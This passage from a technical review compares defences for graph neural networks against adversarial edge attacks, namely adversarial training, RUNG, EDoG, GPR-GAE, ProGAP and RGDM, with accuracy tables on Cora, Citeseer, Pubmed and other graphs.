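|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 → 45.3 | 74.2 → 50.8 | 73.7 → 70.1 |
| Cora | 79.9 → 47.9 | 81.8 → 61.7 | 82.4 → 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 → 48.5 | 83.5 → 57.0 | 83.3 → 74.4 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 → 52.8 | 78.8 → 54.0 | 80.5 → 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 → 35.4 | 72.8 → 49.7 | 73.3 → 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

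These gains are large and come with little or no loss of clean accuracy, except on Squirrel, where most edges join nodes of different classes. The gains depend heavily on the backbone. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy under this attack to only 56.2%, while a Soft-Median model reached 61.5% without adversarial training. GPRGNN can respond to attacks by changing how it weighs near and distant nodes, whereas a GCN's weighting is fixed.

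The model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, so a different attack might do more damage. Its 74.7% on Pubmed is not far above the 71.4% of Kipf and Welling's words-only network, although the two studies used different splits. But on ogbn-arxiv, an attacker needed about twice as many changes to push an adversarially trained GPRGNN below a network that uses no edges, which suggests that the model still used the graph.

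Adversarial training also needs a clean graph to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned the data, the model learns to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned graph, which may reinforce the damage. This was one reason Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their study.

### Limiting the pull of each neighbour

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions about older defences in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, where they ran adaptive evasion attacks on single nodes in Cora ML and Citeseer. Only Soft-Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN were clearly more robust than a GCN, and all three fell below a network that uses no edges as the attack budget grew.

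Hou and colleagues explain both results by how strongly an unusual neighbour can pull on a node. In an ordinary average, the pull grows with the distance $y$ between the two representations. In the three better models it is roughly constant however large $y$ is, so one extreme neighbour can't dominate, but the pulls of many planted neighbours still add up. Their own method, RUNG, uses the penalty

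$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The pull is the slope of this function, $1-y/\gamma$, which falls to zero at $y=\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$, a neighbour at distance 1 has a pull of 0.75, one at distance 3 has a pull of 0.25, and one at distance 5 has none. RUNG in effect drops edges between very different nodes, but it recomputes which edges to drop as the representations change. Hou and colleagues report that it is much more robust than earlier models and keeps its accuracy on clean graphs. An attacker can still choose neighbours at distances below $\gamma$, but each has only a limited pull.

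### Learned edge filters tested adaptively

No method that learns which edges to keep appears to have withstood an attack that outside researchers designed to defeat it. Pro-GNN failed against such an attack. The favourable results for newer methods come from the teams that proposed those methods.

*EDoG* (2022) detects planted edges with a generative model of the graph. The paper reports that the defence was difficult to bypass with a strong adaptive attack. When the type of attack is unknown, however, its detection score reaches only about 0.8, meaning that a planted edge ranks as more suspicious than a genuine one about 80% of the time. A cut-off strict enough to catch most planted edges would probably delete many genuine ones too.

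Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate network, GPR-GAE, to restore a clean graph after random changes. At test time it repairs the graph in several small steps before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes. They report better robustness than earlier methods under evasion attacks. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, tested GPR-GAE on Cora with Metattack. Its accuracy fell only from 66.1% with no attack to 65.2% with 50% of the edges changed. GNNGuard scored 82.5% on the same clean graph, so GPR-GAE was stable but much less accurate. The test may have been unfair to GPR-GAE, because it needs a clean training graph and Metattack poisons that graph.

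Xue and colleagues' own method, ProGAP, learns to recognise planted edges on one graph and then adapts to another by adjusting the features of vulnerable nodes. They report these accuracies under adaptive evasion attacks:

| Graph | GCN | GNNGuard | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| Citeseer | 45.4 | 48.0 | 66.0 |
| Cora-ML | 64.8 | 66.5 | 73.9 |
| Pubmed | 82.4 | out of memory | 84.0 |

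Results for poisoning were similar. Xue and colleagues conclude that ProGAP works even when the attacker knows everything about it, but they also describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses". If the attacks were built for those older defences, ProGAP was tested against attacks transferred from them. The GRAND baseline also looks faulty. It scored 27.80% on Cora-ML in both the evasion and poisoning tests, with almost no variation between runs, as if it had given every paper the same label.

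The most recent test, from November 2026, describes its attacks more clearly. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial labelled nodes, with edges, and adds them to the attacked graph. The generator learns to disregard suspicious edges, but the attacked edges stay in the graph. SG-GSR, a GNN that is already a strong defence, then trains on the enlarged graph. In one adaptive test, Metattack changed the final graph with a budget of 25%. In a harder one, the attack also accounted for the generator's choice of edges. The first three columns of figures come from the harder test.

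| Graph | SG-GSR | SG-GSR with RGDM | Gain | Gain in the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.5 | 76.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Citeseer | 69.2 | 72.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Polblogs | 84.4 | 86.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Pubmed | 84.6 | 86.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The better-informed attack cut RGDM's gain by about a fifth to a quarter on every graph. The extra nodes and labels may account for some of the remaining gain, since they help the classifier even if the edge filter does nothing. Wang and colleagues give no measure of variation for the harder test, and they state that the results support robustness only to these attacks at this budget.
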